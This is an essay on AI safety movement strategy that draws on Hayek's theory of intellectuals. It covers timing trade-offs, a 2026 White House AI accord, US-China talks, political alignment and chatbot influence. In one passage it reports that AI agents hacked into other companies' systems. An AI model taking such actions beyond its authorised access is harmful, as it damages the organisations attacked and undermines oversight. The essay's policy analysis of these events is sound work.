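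People who prefer to work directly with governments and companies point out that officials draft the rules and only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so persuading a few hundred people might be enough. Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that AI safety's best assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He feared that a badly run movement could ruin both. McCoy answered that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence without allies.

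The election settled part of this dispute. A popular movement against parts of the AI industry now exists, and AI safety groups can only decide whether to join it. Leicht's worry about the movement's aims is still reasonable, since a law that moves a data centre to another county doesn't make an AI system easier to control.

### The price of a long delay

Suppose persuading society through intermediaries takes 20 years, and the probability that the main decisions about AI come later than that is *p*. If this slow route is worth *S* when it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, its expected value is *p* × *S*. It is better than a quicker route worth *F* only if *S* is more than 1/*p* times *F*.

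Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades about when AI will match human experts, and the main political decisions could come before or after that date. A simple assumption turns such forecasts into values of *p*. If the decisions are equally likely to come in any year that begins without them, and there is an even chance that they come within *m* years, the probability that they are still to come after *T* years is:

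*p* = 2^(−*T*/*m*)

The table applies this formula to four views about timing. The last column uses a seven-year delay, the longest plausible gap between British journalists' conversion to monetarism and Labour's first monetary target.

| Even chance that the main decisions come within | *p* for a 20-year delay | How many times better the slow route must be | *p* for a 7-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
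| 5 years | 6% | 16 | 38% |
| 10 years | 25% | 4 | 62% |
| 20 years | 50% | 2 | 78% |
| 40 years | 71% | 1.4 | 89% |

Two people can therefore agree about how persuasion works and still disagree about strategy. Someone who expects the decisions within five years should choose the slow route only if it would achieve 16 times as much as the quick one, while someone who expects them in about 40 years needs it to achieve only slightly more. Cutting the delay from 20 years to seven would make the same work six times as valuable to the first person, but only about 25% more valuable to the second.

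These figures understate the value of the slow route because they are based on the assumption that persuasion is all or nothing. A journalist who changes his mind in the third year can influence a decision in the fourth. A donor can also fund both routes. The first few reporters he pays for probably each achieve more than the hundredth, so even a donor with a five-year forecast might spend some money on slow work.

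Some of the 20 years may also have passed already, since Yudkowsky's circle worked out most of its argument between 2005 and 2008. But Hayek would have counted from when the more active intellectuals adopted the idea, and there is little sign that most columnists and teachers have adopted MIRI's view.

One reader asked Vaughan whether neoliberalism might have spread simply because it described the world more accurately. Another replied with the example of the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevented infection but presented the idea so badly that his colleagues rejected it. A third pointed out that hospitals adopted handwashing a few decades later, so good strategy mainly makes a correct idea spread sooner. With AI, that earlier spread could be most of a campaign's benefit.

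### Does a crisis shorten the wait?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term President Trump wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The head of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though it allows for governments to turn its measures into law later.

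On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. This is quick, but no law penalises a company that misses a date. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can look for a lenient auditor.

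Diplomacy moved just as fast, and it did not require novelists or schoolteachers to change their minds first. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US and China would begin formal talks by November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the talks should let each side warn the other directly of serious incidents and share methods of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

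The crisis explains less about state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new state AI laws in 2025, before the incidents. Some later changes weakened regulation. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a version that removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

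Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. MIRI already wanted a pause in 2024, so the incidents may have helped bring an available idea into Congress, as Friedman thought crises do. But Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and Trump, who favours rapid AI development, can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, and his opponents won only 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

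The crisis thus shortened the wait for promises and talks to a few months, but a binding restriction that companies oppose may still take years. This makes it risky to rely on the next crisis, because the incident that finally produces a strong law could also do irreversible damage.

### Independence from companies and parties

Hayek warned that a liberal who took businessmen's support would lose credibility with intellectuals, and he wanted leaders who could resist "the blandishments of power and influence". It is fair to infer that AI safety groups should keep their distance from AI companies. It is less clear that they should also keep their distance from political parties, since that rule comes more from Fisher and the IEA than from Hayek's essay.

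AI safety is far from independent of the industry. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, others would suspect something had gone wrong. The White House accord also creates a practical need for independence, because few people will be reassured by an auditor who hopes to work for the company he is checking.

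AI safety communicators may lose more support by staying independent than the neoliberals did. Vaughan noted that businesses were natural allies of the free-market movement and thought their support was probably crucial to its success in the United States. Some AI companies support regulation, but limits on what they may build would directly threaten their plans.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) discusses the danger of belonging to one political party. He divides people who worry about AI into two camps. One fears that AI will let a few terrorists or companies do enormous harm, and wants central control to prevent it. He thinks this view appeals most to Democrats. The other fears that a few officials, companies or AI systems will gain too much power, and wants to spread control widely. He associates this view with Republicans and Silicon Valley. It is also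 close to Hayek's fear of central planners. Ngo worries that the two camps will become as hostile to each other as the parties are. He wants rules with strong checks and balances, modeled on the US Constitution, that both camps could trust.

Several readers disagreed with parts of the argument. One said Ngo had believed Elon Musk's talk of decentralisation too readily, and Ngo conceded that he should have distinguished more carefully between a group's stated platform and its real motives. Another thought campaigners had helped to polarise AI by pushing it into politics before ordinary people cared about it, and quoted a suggestion that the public letter calling for a pause should have waited until spring 2026. But waiting would also have had a drawback, since lawmakers can only take up a proposal in a crisis if they have heard of it.

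AI safety groups have a strong reason to keep allies in both parties in the new Congress. Democrats won both houses, and the Democrat Lori Trahan may advance a bill on the most advanced AI models without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Such a bill could pass the House but would still need Trump's signature. In Britain, a party with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, so the Centre for Policy Studies gained more by working inside one party than it could have by staying neutral.

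### A future worth wanting

Hayek thought socialism had succeeded because only socialists offered an explicit picture of a future society. AI companies are in a similar position today. They promise cures for diseases and great wealth, while people who call for restraint can easily seem to be defending the status quo. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the White House adopted the term "super intelligence" to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hayek's argument suggests that AI safety groups need their own picture of the future. They might describe a country that gets most of AI's medical and scientific benefits more slowly, with people still able to change course.

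Vaughan thought that effective altruists did not yet have the courage to be Utopian. One of his readers disagreed, seeing plenty of Utopian thinking in their work on the far future. Several years later, another reader suggested that effective altruists should talk less about ending poverty and more about everyone having a good standard of living.

The ballot measures on data centres are some evidence against this advice, because campaigners won votes by opposing something. A local vote on a building is much smaller than a lasting change in how a society treats a technology, so Hayek could still be right about the long run. A greater concern is that an attractive picture of safe, powerful AI may make people want to build it sooner. Bostrom's warnings helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and a hopeful book could have had a stronger effect. Vaughan also feared that Utopian faith could turn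 into dogma. He suggested that the neoliberals' faith in markets had encouraged financial deregulation that may have contributed to the 2008 crisis, though he was wary of blaming it on a single cause.

### The general argument and the detail

Hayek believed that sound objections to a particular plan would achieve nothing while intellectuals accepted the general idea behind it. This suggests that AI safety campaigners should first win agreement that nobody should be allowed to build systems people cannot control. They could leave details, such as which models are large enough to regulate and who audits them, until later.

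The Shenzhen meeting shows a weakness in that plan. China's state news agency said Xi wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control", and Bessent described much the same aim. Both governments could accept the principle because it did not commit them to limiting the models their companies build.

Trahan and Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how much can depend on the detail. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would allow stricter state laws. A lawmaker could support either version in the name of AI safety, but under the original, a state might be unable to act if the federal rules proved too weak.

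Hayek accepted that details matter. Supporters of school vouchers learned this when Joseph accepted their principle but could not find a scheme he thought would work. In AI policy, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would override state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

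Ngo gives a further reason to work on detail early. He argues that a movement large enough to change national policy can do great harm by choosing the wrong measures. His main example is environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power. Similarly, restrictions on openly published AI models might slow research into how they work, and central control over AI might make it easier for someone to seize power. Ngo asked his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about 20%, and one reader objected that fossil fuel companies were already causing climate change without environmentalists' involvement. Even so, people can agree that AI is dangerous without knowing which laws would make it safer.

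### Experts with their own audience

In Hayek's account, the public hears of an expert's work only if intellectuals choose to pass it on. But many of the best-known people who warn about AI are researchers or company executives, and some can speak directly to the president. Ngo observes that concern has spread through the field from leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he expects nearly everyone to share it as the systems improve. If he is right, people will worry mainly because of what AI can do, and journalists will influence which remedies people prefer more than whether they worry.

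Hayek's distinction between experts and intellectuals still helps here. An engineer is an expert on how a model behaved in a test but usually not on how the model will affect elections, though his audience may trust him equally on both.

Company employees also have the first-hand knowledge that Schumpeter thought intellectuals lacked, but they have a financial interest too. An executive's warning may be sincere and still advertise how powerful his product is, while his reassurance may protect its sales. The public therefore needs someone to compare what different experts say and find out who pays them. Journalists can do this without much technical training if they also consult independent specialists.

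### Video makers and chatbots

Podcasters and video makers fit Hayek's definition of an intellectual well. They talk about many subjects and usually hear of new ideas before their audiences do. Many have no employer, so no owner can hire them for their opinions or fire them. But they depend on sponsors and platforms' recommendation systems, and their viewers can leave at any moment. A video maker who believes AI could cause human extinction still has to make something people will watch.

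Chatbots fit part of the definition even better, since they produce fluent text on almost any subject. But Hayek's second premise, that intellectuals escape their employers' control, does not apply to them, because a company can change how its chatbot answers millions of people by adding one instruction.

This happened at Musk's company xAI in February 2025, when users found that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee and removed the instruction. Ngo's readers argued about whether Musk had wanted it, but the case is worrying even if he had not, because a newspaper owner could never have changed every reporter's work so easily. Ngo argued that whoever controlled AI centrally could shape people's opinions much more flexibly than someone who controlled Facebook's news feed. Governments are starting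 to own such intermediaries too. In September 2026, Trump ordered officials to put a chatbot on America.gov to help people find public services.

Chatbots can change minds, at least when people agree to a conversation. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, so the result is better evidence of what a chatbot's owner could achieve than of the effect of ordinary use.

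For AI safety groups, persuading intermediaries may therefore come to include persuading AI companies about how their chatbots answer questions on the dangers of AI. The companies have a stake in those answers. Outsiders could monitor the companies by asking each chatbot the same questions every month and publishing any changes.

### Restraint on one technology

Hayek offered intellectuals a general philosophy, and he thought ideas gained power by being general. A belief that companies should not build uncontrollable AI applies to only one subject, so according to his theory it should spread less easily.

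The British record suggests that this disadvantage may not be serious. Monetarism was a fairly specific doctrine, and it succeeded when ministers had an urgent problem that it promised to solve. AI safety also requires changing the behaviour of far fewer people than Hayek's liberalism did. About a dozen companies and a few governments could carry out most of what its supporters want, even if many teachers and novelists remained unconvinced.

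In another respect AI safety campaigners have the harder task. A country can benefit from free trade even if its neighbours do not adopt it, but limiting its own AI companies may give it little protection if another country builds the same systems without limits. Campaigners therefore have to influence several governments at about the same time. Hayek said intellectuals formed almost the only approach to an international community, but the American press can do little to change opinion in China, where the state controls publishing.

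Campaigners could also connect AI safety to a broader principle. McCoy told Transformer that job losses, surveillance and the risk of extinction all resulted from letting a few investors and executives gain great power without answering to anyone. A columnist could apply that principle to many subjects, as Hayek would have advised. But adopting it would commit the movement to a position on billionaires, which might drive away some of the Republicans whose votes it needs.
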